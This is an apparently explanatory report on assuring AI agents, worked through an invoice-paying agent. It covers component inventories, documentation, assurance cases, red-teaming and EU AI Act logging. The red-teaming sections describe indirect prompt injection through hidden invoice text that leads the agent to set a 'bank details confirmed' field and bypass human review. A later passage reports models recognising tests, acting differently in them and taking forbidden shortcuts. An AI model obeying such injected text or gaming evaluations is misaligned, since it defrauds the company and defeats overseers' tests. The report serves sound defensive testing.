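Suppliers have little reason to produce AI BOMs until customers ask for them, and customers find it hard to ask while nobody agrees on what an AI BOM must contain. Friedman and Leiserson see risks in starting with either the definition or the demand. Without a deadline, experts who first try to agree on the contents may talk for years. If governments or large customers demand AI BOMs first, each may want a different version, and suppliers may oppose the whole idea.

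A third option is to require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it. Friedman and Leiserson consider this a good start, but customers would have to trust that the inventory exists and contact every supplier whenever a new threat appears. They recommend a working group on the contents and a fixed timetable that ends in a requirement. Their model legislation allows 540 days to define the minimum elements and another 180 days to write them into procurement rules.

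US experience with ordinary SBOMs, summarised by Morgan Lewis, suggests that such timetables can slip. The Food and Drug Administration has required SBOMs for internet-connected medical devices since 2023 and can refuse an application if its SBOM is deficient. But the Commerce Department dropped a plan to make carmakers and importers file SBOMs after companies objected that the information was sensitive. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew its requirement that agencies collect security attestations from software suppliers. Such government requirements seem to work best where a regulator decides whether a product may be sold, and no regulator does this for an agent that pays invoices.

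Requiring too many fields can also be counterproductive. Rajbahadur and colleagues found that practitioners resisted early drafts that tried to cover every detail, because most organisations don't keep records that detailed. A customer who demands all 50 G7 elements may receive a document with many fields marked "unknown".

The company with the invoice agent can require an inventory in its contract without waiting for a standard. Friedman and Leiserson's model clause requires a supplier to keep an inventory of "software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools, and services" that allows it to assess new vulnerabilities quickly. The company could also require the supplier to hand over the inventory with each release, state which tools each agent can use and with what permissions, and mark every entry as checked by hash, attested or unknown. Even a supplier that keeps its training data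 secret should be able to agree to these terms.

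## Writing documentation and an assurance case that outsiders can check

Providers and deployers use documents other than the component inventory to explain what an agent is for, how well it works and why a company should let it spend money. Each document is written for a different reader. Most describe the system, but an assurance case also argues from evidence that the system is good enough for a particular use.

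### Who writes each document and who reads it

| Document | Writer | Main readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Model developer | Companies that build on the model | The model's purpose, test results and known limits |
| System card | Provider of the finished system | Customers, researchers, the public | How the model, tools and safeguards behave together |
| Technical documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities and outside assessors | How the system meets the EU AI Act |
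| Instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system | The deployer | How to operate, oversee and maintain the system |
| Impact assessment | Often the deployer | Management, sometimes a regulator | Who could be harmed, and what the organisation will do about it |

Model cards date from a 2019 proposal by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The developer of the invoice agent's hosted model can report the model's general test results, but knows nothing about the company's payment system. Even a good result on refusing harmful requests may not carry over to an agent. In *Beyond Task Success*, a review of 24 sources, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) cite research in which models that refused a request in text did not reliably refuse to carry it out with a tool. A system card is more useful here if it reports tests of the whole agent.

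The technical documentation is much longer. *Annex IV*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists nine parts: a general description, the design and development process, monitoring and control, the choice of performance metrics, risk management, changes over the system's life, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity, and the plan for monitoring the system after its release. An outsider can check some of this quite easily, such as whether the people responsible have dated and signed the test reports, as the annex requires.

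The provider must also describe how the system interacts with other software and how it uses models or tools from other suppliers. Annex IV does not specifically mention permissions, so the provider of a screening agent could describe the agent's connection to the applicant database without saying that its account can delete applications. The original Act let small and medium-sized companies give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which outside assessors have to accept. The Digital Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger companies, known as "small mid-caps".

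Deployers receive the instructions for use but have no general right to see the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out the minimum contents of the instructions, including the accuracy the provider measured, circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable risks, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Because deployers must follow the instructions, they should read them before buying. If the instructions for a screening agent require recruiters to read every rejected application, the agent may save them little time.

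Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to systems for critical infrastructure. The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who could be affected and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

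Many deployers will also need a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires when the processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Digital Omnibus lets deployers refer to this assessment instead of repeating it. Article 26 of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when writing the assessment.

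| Deployer | What it must write | What it must obtain |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer with the invoice agent | Neither assessment under the AI Act | Nothing under the AI Act |
| A manufacturer with a screening agent | A data protection assessment, if the risk is high | Instructions for use |
| A city council with a screening agent | A fundamental rights assessment, and a data protection assessment if the risk is high | Instructions for use |

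The company with the invoice agent therefore has to use the contract to get the documents it needs from the vendor. It could require the vendor to supply everything on the Article 13 list, which would be quicker than writing its own list and harder for the vendor to call unreasonable.

The company can also assess the agent's impact voluntarily. ISO/IEC 42005, which ISO (2025) published in May 2025, provides guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Its table of contents lists intended and unintended uses, data, models, affected people, benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse, and an annex contains a sample template. An assessment of the invoice agent might identify harms that the finance director's tolerance for fraud losses does not cover. For example, a late payment that hardly matters to a large supplier could leave a self-employed electrician unable to pay the rent.

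### What providers of agents publish

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what developers disclose about 30 widely used agents. From 95 candidates, they chose general-purpose products that people can use without programming skills: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public sources, as of 31 December 2025, and ran no tests of their own. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers made substantive comments.

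The Index has eight fields per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the resulting 240 were empty. The business platforms had the highest share of empty fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for the chat applications. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23. Staufer and colleagues found documented outside tests only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

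Only four agents in the AI Agent Index had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, so even in that group most developers published no safety evaluation of the agent. A University of Cambridge article on the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, includes the criticism that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

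For its Breeze agents, HubSpot lists compliance certifications and says that a security firm ran a penetration test, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. A buyer can confirm that a test took place, but not whether it included a forged invoice.

These counts cover only the tests that vendors have published. A vendor may have run good tests and show them only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The Index is also almost a year old and leaves out specialised products such as the invoice agent. But its results suggest that a buyer will probably have to ask vendors for test results, especially for tests of the agent as a whole.

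### The parts of an assurance case

Even if the vendor hands over everything the buyer asks for, the buyer still has to work out whether those several hundred pages support the decision to let the agent pay invoices. An assurance case sets out that reasoning, and is usually called a safety case when it concerns safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how organisations use these cases to decide whether to build, deploy, buy or license a system.

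*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing "unacceptable harm" over the next three months. This gives readers a number and a period to check. The claim also covers any updates made in that period, so the case has to address versions of the agent that don't exist yet.

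Smaller claims support the top claim and together should be enough to establish it. Each eventually rests on evidence such as a test result. Warrants state what each step of the argument depends on. Defeaters are doubts that could undermine a claim, such as "the test used an older version". *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) builds on eliminative argumentation, a method in which confidence in a claim grows as the writer finds and removes such doubts.

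The RobotCorp case was written to help managers decide whether to fund more work, so its conclusion is only that RobotCorp could make a convincing safety case after adding certain controls and collecting the missing evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy. A buyer should therefore check which decision a case was written for.

### A case for the invoice agent

The finance director's yearly tolerance of 10,000 euros equals two payments at the agent's limit, so the top claim could be: "Over the next twelve months, the current version of the invoice agent will pay an average of no more than two forged invoices per 40,000 payments." As in the earlier example, the company checks all payments to new or recently changed accounts. It supports the claim with four sub-claims.

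| Sub-claim | Evidence | The top claim fails if | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters send 20 forged invoices a year | The company's fraud records | They send more than 33 | The records omit fraud that nobody noticed |
| The agent would pay 20% of them | A test in which it paid 10 of 50 | It would pay more than 33% | Real forgeries may be better than the test ones |
| The payment system sends all of those to an employee | Its settings and trial payments | It sends fewer than about 71% | A fraudster gets the supplier's record changed, then waits until the change no longer counts as recent |
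| The employee misses 30% of what arrives | An experiment on searching pictures | The employee misses more than 50% | Checking invoices is a different task |

Multiplying the figures gives 20 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2 forged invoices paid per year, which is below two. Each threshold in the table assumes the other three figures are correct.

The claim is only about an average. If forgeries get through independently at an average rate of 1.2 a year, the company would still pay three or more in about one year in eight. If the finance director meant that losses must never exceed 10,000 euros, this case supports the wrong claim.

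Koch and Wellbrock propose asking whether software can observe an event, apply a clear rule to it and intervene in time, and whether records could later prove what happened. The payment system can detect that an account is new and hold the payment, so it can enforce the third sub-claim directly. Deciding whether an invoice is genuine may require a person's judgement, and the company can establish how many forged invoices it paid only afterwards, from its records.

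There is little evidence on the agent itself. With 10 failures in 50 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 34%, just enough to make the top claim false. The company can fix this with a larger test. If the agent paid 100 of 500 forged invoices, the upper end of the plausible range would fall to about 24%.

The multiplication also depends on an unstated assumption that approvers are as good at spotting the forgeries that deceived the agent as at spotting any others. This may well be false, since a convincing letterhead could deceive both. If approvers missed 60% of these invoices, the company would pay 2.4 forgeries a year. It should therefore test its approvers with forgeries that the agent has already accepted.

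The assurance case is weakest on the number of forged invoices, because no test of the agent can establish it. Fraudsters decide how many to send, and may send more once they learn that an agent is paying the bills. If they sent 100 a year, the company would expect to pay six of them and lose up to 30,000 euros.

The company could make the claim conditional on receiving no more than 33 forged invoices a year. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under certain conditions. The company can monitor this condition reasonably well, because on these figures it would catch about 19 of every 20 forgeries. If it caught more than eight in a quarter, it could suspend payments to new accounts until it had reviewed the assurance case.

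It could also widen the margin. If phoning suppliers cut the employee's miss rate to 5%, the top claim would hold for up to 200 forged invoices a year. In this example, the phone calls would strengthen the case more than switching to a model that paid 10% of forgeries instead of 20%.

### The danger of arguing for a fixed conclusion

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go ahead. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers may try to show that their system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. Confirmation bias could lead them to choose tests that are less likely to reveal dangerous abilities. The builder of the invoice agent could do the same by testing it on forgeries with obvious spelling mistakes. The case would then draw an unreliable conclusion from accurate figures.

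In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft over the preceding years. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, had supported the work without checking it properly.

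It is harder to tell how much assurance cases have helped with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body, between 2005 and 2009. In 2010 it began asking manufacturers for assurance cases as part of a wider effort to make the pumps safer, so several things changed at once.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. I think this objection is right about cases that nobody challenges, but weaker as an argument against writing them at all. A company without an assurance case still has reasons for believing its agent is safe, and those reasons are just as open to bias. Writing them down lets an outsider notice that the 30% miss rate came from an experiment with pictures.

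When a company writes its case also affects how honest the case is likely to be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises much of the work on frontier AI for treating a safety case as a justification written after development, which is only part of its purpose in other industries. If the company had drafted its case before building the invoice agent, it would have seen how much depended on the employee's check, and the approval screen would still have been easy to redesign.

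Leveson, a safety engineer, went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), proposing that the analysis should try to show that the system is unsafe. A company can assign this task to a critic who does not report to the agent's owner or the vendor. For the invoice agent, a fraud investigator might be a good critic. The critic needs enough time, access to the raw test results and permission to send the agent forged invoices. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case suggests that an independent critic is of little use without doing the checking.

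Language models can help by quickly proposing many doubts about an assurance case, but someone has to separate the serious ones from the irrelevant ones. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* tries to automate part of this sorting. A company would be unwise to use the model that runs the agent as the only critic, since it may overlook the same problems in both roles.

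The company should also record the evidence against its claim, including tests it later dropped. If the agent paid 18 of 50 forgeries in a first test and 10 of 50 after the builder changed the prompt, the company should report both results and explain why the second is the better guide. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the agent improved or the builder kept testing until the result looked acceptable. Setting the pass mark before the first test also helps.

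Each doubt then needs a named owner and a status. The owner can answer it, but only the critic should be able to close it. The first page of the case should show how many doubts remain open, and whoever approves the launch should sign below that number.

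## Turning red-team findings into controls and retests

The invoice agent's assurance case depends on how often the agent pays forged invoices, and the most direct way to find out is to send it forged invoices. This is an example of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. A red team looks for the invoice the agent handles worst, rather than checking typical invoices as an ordinary test does. The company benefits only if it then fixes what the team found and tests again.

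### Planning the exercise

The company should write the plan before the first attack, so that nobody can decide afterwards that an awkward result doesn't count.

The scope states which parts of the system the team may attack. For the invoice agent, it should run from the mailbox to the payment system and include the screen where employees approve payments. The model and two of the three tools run on other companies' servers, so the company must first check that its contracts allow such tests. The scope should also cover failures that involve no attacker. NIST's request for comments on agent security in the Federal Register (2026) covered attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning. As Wallsten and Lam note, it also covered untampered models that meet a goal in a harmful way. An agent that splits a large invoice to clear a backlog would be an example.

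The threat model describes the attacker's aims, knowledge and abilities. One plausible attacker is a fraudster who has a genuine invoice from a supplier, can email the company as often as they like, and wants a payment to their own account. Another is an employee who knows the approval rules, can log in to some systems, and wants an invoice for 9,000 euros paid without approval. The team needs different tests for each attacker because their aims, knowledge and access differ.

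The test environment should be a copy of the live system, with the same model version, instructions, permissions and approval rules, but invented bank accounts and no connection to the bank. Replaying recordings takes fewer resources. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan collected 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents. It inserted attacks only where an outsider could plausibly have placed them, then let the tested model continue from that point. According to the report, a model may behave unexpectedly when it takes over a run from a different model.

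The team should run its attacks with the defences outside the model switched off, and again with them on. The first result shows how much the company relies on those defences, and the second shows how well they work. Published results often cover only the first kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model's behaviour as an agent without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production.

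The success criterion needs particular care because different criteria can produce considerably different counts. For the invoice agent, the team could count every forged payment the agent requests, every one the payment system releases, or only those that nobody notices. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful in most scenarios only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official attack success rate was 8.5% because it concealed the action in only about half of those attempts.

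The measured attack success rate also depends on the judging method. In *INFUSE* (2026), an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. The company can avoid most of this problem by using the payment system's records to see which payments went out.

Finally, the company has to choose who will attack the agent. The agent's builder knows the system best but tends to test for problems it has already thought of. A fraud investigator knows what real forgeries look like, and a security tester knows how to attack a model. Buyers of outside red-teaming have no common specification for judging its quality. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked writing such a specification as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for a company that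 sells red-teaming, but buyers would benefit from a specification too.

### Naming attacks with NIST's taxonomy

Testers use words such as "injection", "hijacking" and "poisoning" loosely, which makes their results hard to compare. NIST's taxonomy gives them a shared vocabulary. The latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A company can use the same categories in its threat model.

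According to NIST, the 2025 edition divided attacks on generative AI into evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse. It also covered indirect prompt injection and attacks through suppliers. The table applies these classes to the invoice agent. The classes can overlap, since an indirect prompt injection might aim to extract private data.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | For the invoice agent |
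|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the system misjudges it | A false invoice that appears to match an order |
| Poisoning | Plants false data that the system learns from or looks up | A false contract in the retrieval index |
| Privacy | Extracts information the system should protect | An email that gets the agent to reveal another supplier's details |
| Misuse | Gets the system to do something its operator forbids | An employee who persuades the agent to split a payment |
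| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in content the system reads | An invoice with hidden text |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a component before it reaches the user | A payment tool with altered code |

The November draft focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. Vassilev, who introduced the first index in the 2025 edition, explained that it lets people refer to specific attacks and mitigations and companies build products that check compliance. The invoice agent's owner could cite an index entry in the risk register and ask vendors to cite entries in their test reports. If two vendors both say they tested for "prompt injection", the buyer could then see whether they tested the same thing. The final version may change the entries, so each reference should include the edition and date.

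The team can also use the index to find gaps by marking each attack as tested, not applicable or not tested, with a reason. But a complete set of marks does not show that the team tested any attack well.

### What published tests have found

NIST's early tests show how much a red-team result depends on the attacks used. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described tests of agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated office, travel, chat and banking environments. The strongest known attack took control of the agent 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments. The model was the same in both tests, so a company that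 used only the known attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk.

A public competition in March and April 2025 repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 attacks succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Instructions hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The first figure is more relevant to the invoice agent, which gets most of its text from outsiders.

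The competition's overall success rate of 12.7% is based on user sessions. A participant could make several attempts in one session, and only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Anyone comparing two success rates should therefore check the denominator of each.

Dziemian and colleagues reported on a follow-up competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures do not show that agents became safer after the first competition, because the scenarios were different and most attacks in the second had to stay hidden from the user. The attackers could also see the conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which a fraudster usually couldn't see. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable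 models were not consistently more robust, so a company cannot choose a secure model from general benchmark scores.

By autumn 2026, the best models resisted almost all the attacks that people had found in such competitions. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore used AI agents as the attackers in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

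| Target model | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly secure against a weaker attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash, but failed in a third of the scenarios when the attacker was another copy of Argon and had more attempts. A test report should therefore state who or what carried out the attacks and how many attempts they had.

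These results don't predict how often the invoice agent would pay a fraudster. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. Most of the actions they asked for were also harmless, and a model might be more likely to refuse a request to send money to a new account. Their attackers could see how the target responded to each attempt, whereas a fraudster who emails the company may learn only whether the money arrives. But a fraudster could practise on the same hosted model first and send the company only the attack that worked.

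### Two calculations for reading a result

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were above that, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

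| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005%, or one in 20,000 |

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

An attacker who can keep trying may succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test in which all 300 attempts fail cannot rule out a 1% success rate, so it cannot rule out an attacker who would probably succeed within 100 emails.

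Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This assumption often fails, for three reasons.

First, the attempts may be too similar. If the red team sends the same forged invoice 300 times, the upper bound applies only to that invoice. For a bound that covers forged invoices in general, the team needs to test many different ones that resemble what a fraudster might send.

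Second, some targets are much harder than others. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Assuming independent attempts with the same chance of success would predict 38% for ten, which is fairly accurate, but 99% for 100, which is far too pessimistic. This is probably because some attacks kept failing however often the tester repeated them. CAISI saw a similar pattern when it tried attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas at least one of 25 independent attempts at 57% would almost certainly have succeeded.

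Third, attackers learn from their failures. In the Google DeepMind tests, the strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. After 320 attempts, the rate was 34%, compared with the roughly 26% expected if every attempt had the same chance of success. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with an attacker that improves. Defenders can learn too, for example by blocking a sender after the first forged invoice, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

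### Following one finding on the invoice agent

Suppose the red team sends the invoice agent a forged invoice for 4,800 euros with a new bank account and hidden text. The payment system should hold the payment for an employee to review because the bank account is new. But a field called "bank details confirmed" lets employees who have already phoned the supplier skip the second check, and nobody had noticed that the agent also had permission to fill it in. The hidden text leads the agent to fill it in, and the payment system releases the money to an invented account in the test environment.

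The team first has to reproduce the result. A model can respond differently to the same input, so a single run is weak evidence, whether the attack succeeds or fails. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already worked, many failed, even on the same model. The team therefore sends the invoice 20 times, resetting the agent's memory before each run, and the payment goes out six times. It then makes 50 varied forgeries with different suppliers, layouts and amounts, and 12 of them (24%) succeed. When the team removes the hidden text from these invoices, none skips the employee's check, which confirms that the text caused the problem.

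Next, the company rates the finding by its likelihood and consequences. CAISI recommends looking at each harmful task separately, because an average can lump a harmless email together with the theft of a user's files. The company expects about 20 forged invoices a year. If all of them contained such text, the agent would pay about five, and the company could lose 24,000 euros, well above the finance director's tolerance of 10,000. The loss could be much higher if a fraudster noticed the method worked and sent hundreds more, since only the daily cap of 200,000 euros would limit the payments. The company rates the risk as high and immediately suspends the agent's payments to new accounts.

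The risk register entry describes the problem in words the finance director can understand. It also records the attack class, the versions of the model and instructions, the test results, the rating, the temporary measure and a deadline. The forged invoices belong in a restricted folder, because anyone who can read them can reuse them. The company also adds the finding to the assurance case, which had claimed that whenever a payment is going to a new account, the payment system refers it to an employee.

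The company then removes the agent's permission to confirm bank details, because this control works whatever the model has read. As a second layer, it filters out hidden text before the model reads the invoice, which would stop this trick but might not stop the next one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists limited permissions and checks on inputs and outputs among the established controls that deployers can use. The company decides against adding an instruction to ignore hidden text, because the model might not follow it and a change to the instructions would require new tests of everything else the agent does.

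The team retests with 50 new forged invoices, because the builder may have adjusted the filter to the old ones. With the filter switched off, the agent tries to confirm the bank details in 13 cases, so the model is as easy to deceive as before. The payment system refuses all 13 attempts and refers the payments to an employee. An administrator also checks the permission settings and sends several requests directly from the agent's account, all of which fail. For a fixed rule like this one, the direct check is better evidence than hundreds more forged invoices.

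The team still needs the forged invoices to look for other ways around the employee. It makes 300 varied attempts with the filter on, and the payment system releases no payment without a check. By the first formula, the success rate for attacks of this kind is probably below 1%. The team also runs 200 genuine old invoices to make sure the agent still pays them.

Some risk remains because the employee can miss a forgery. Across both sets of 50, the hidden text deceived the agent in 25% of cases. With 20 forged invoices a year and an employee who misses 30% of them, the company would pay an average of 1.5 forged invoices a year, at a cost of up to 7,500 euros. This is just within the finance director's tolerance. The true share of cases in which the agent is deceived could plausibly be as high as 35%, which would raise the expected loss to about 10,500 euros. The calculation leaves out any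 benefit from the filter because the company doesn't know how many real attacks it would stop.

The finance director accepts this remaining risk in writing. The head of accounts payable becomes the owner of the entry and has to arrange a new test whenever the model, the payment tool or the agent's permissions change. The payment administrator maintains the setting but cannot close the entry. The finding has changed three of the company's records:

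| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, Measure 2.7 (security) | Tests with false bank details only | Tests with hidden instructions, their results and the conditions for a retest |
| Permission in the payment system | The agent and employees can confirm bank details | Only two named employees can |
| Log field | "Bank details confirmed: yes" | Who confirmed them and when, and any refused attempt by the agent |

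The new log field also helps the company detect attacks on the live system. The agent has no legitimate reason to confirm bank details, so a refused attempt probably means someone has sent it a forged invoice.

### What a clean result leaves open

A clean result applies only to the attacks the team tried. The 300 attempts provide little evidence of how the agent would handle a false contract in the retrieval index or a tampered payment tool. They also become less informative as attackers improve. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) warns that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. The company should therefore retest when a much stronger attacking model becomes available, even if its own agent hasn't changed. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that a more resistant model is probably not enough without other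 defences.

The live system may also differ from the test environment, where the supplier records are tidy, the agent's memory is empty and the approver knows that a red team is at work. In live use, the agent may have months of stored notes, and the approver may be covering for a colleague on holiday. The company can reduce these differences by testing with a copy of the agent's real memory and by planting forged invoices in the live queue, with payment blocked.

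A more recent problem is that some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, an AI judge found that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's system card and criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

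A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in an artificial environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it covers a single environment and a different kind of misbehaviour. Neither post shows that a model resists prompt injection better when it suspects a test, but the company can't assume that its own results are free of the effect.

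The company could check for this by rerunning its 50 existing forgeries with an added sentence stating that this is a test. If the number of deceived runs fell from 13 to three, the agent's behaviour would clearly depend on whether it expects a test, and the company should treat its other results as too optimistic. If the number stayed the same, the company would learn less, because the model may have recognised the test both times. The planted invoices in the live queue are harder to recognise as tests, provided they come from ordinary-looking addresses and don't all use the same invented supplier.

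A model's ability to recognize tests matters much less for controls outside the model. The payment system blocks the agent's attempts to confirm bank details whether or not the model detects a test.

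## Keeping an audit trail of what the agent did

Tests cover only the invoices the company chose to send. To find out what the agent did with a real invoice, the company needs an audit trail, a protected record of events that it can use to reconstruct the agent's actions later. Suppose a supplier phones in January because a payment of 1,840 euros, due in early December, never arrived. The company has to find out whether the agent paid, into which account, on what information and under whose authority. Asking the model won't help, because it retains nothing between runs except what the scaffolding stores.

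### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the Act's main rule on logs, which is that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the provider after the sale and by the deployer during use. Article 12 lists mandatory fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which events to record.

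Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. According to the AI Act Service Desk, financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires.

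This leaves a gap when a vendor hosts the screening agent, because the vendor may control all of the logs. The employer then has nothing to keep under Article 26(6), and neither article entitles it to a copy. If the supplier of the applicant database is neither provider nor deployer of the agent, neither article covers its logs. An employer that wants to be able to answer a rejected applicant's complaint after seven months should therefore put access to the logs and a longer retention period in its contracts.

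None of these articles applies to the invoice agent, which isn't high-risk. The company needs the agent's logs for its own accounts and for handling phone calls like the supplier's.

### Whether logs have to be tamper-proof

Article 12 of the Act does not mention tampering, signatures or hashes. Some vendors admit this, and FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) states that the article "says nothing about how to protect records from tampering". Others claim that the Act requires logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Mickai's *The clause most AI logging will fail* describes a "quiet requirement" to prove that a record was never altered, but the same page more accurately calls the question "unwritten".

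The Help Net Security article, whose author is developing a tool for signing logs, argues more convincingly that logs someone could silently alter have no value as evidence, even though Article 12 doesn't say "tamper-proof". This is still too strong, because an ordinary log showing a payment of 1,840 euros is useful evidence if the bank statement shows the same payment. Protection matters most for events that nobody else recorded, such as the text the model received.

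Data-protection law separately requires appropriate security for personal data in logs, but it doesn't prescribe a technique either.

Technical standards may add more detail. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on logging, according to its *General FAQ*. Two related drafts were in progress in June 2026: the international ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached the final-draft stage, and the European prEN 18229-1, which was open for comment. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international draft supplies the technical basis and the European draft connects that work to the Act.

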